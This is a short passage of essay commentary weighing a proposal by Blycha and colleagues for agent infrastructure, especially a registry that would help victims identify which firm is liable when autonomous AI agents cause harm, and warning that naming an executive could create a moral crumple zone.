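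Blycha and colleagues argue that legal and economic systems can't keep working alongside autonomous agents without infrastructure of this kind. That seems too strong, because the Canadian tribunal dealt with Air Canada's chatbot without any of it. But the chatbot obviously belonged to the airline, and the companies involved would be harder to identify if agents from several firms had caused the harm together. The registry may therefore be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would help victims find out whom to sue. The rest is far from proven. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation as open questions, and they count participants outside the framework among its limits.

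A registry could also make the moral crumple zone worse. If the chair maker entered the executive's name beside all hundred agents, anyone looking for someone to blame would quickly find her. The entry should name the firm as the party that pays, and list the executive only for the powers she actually has.
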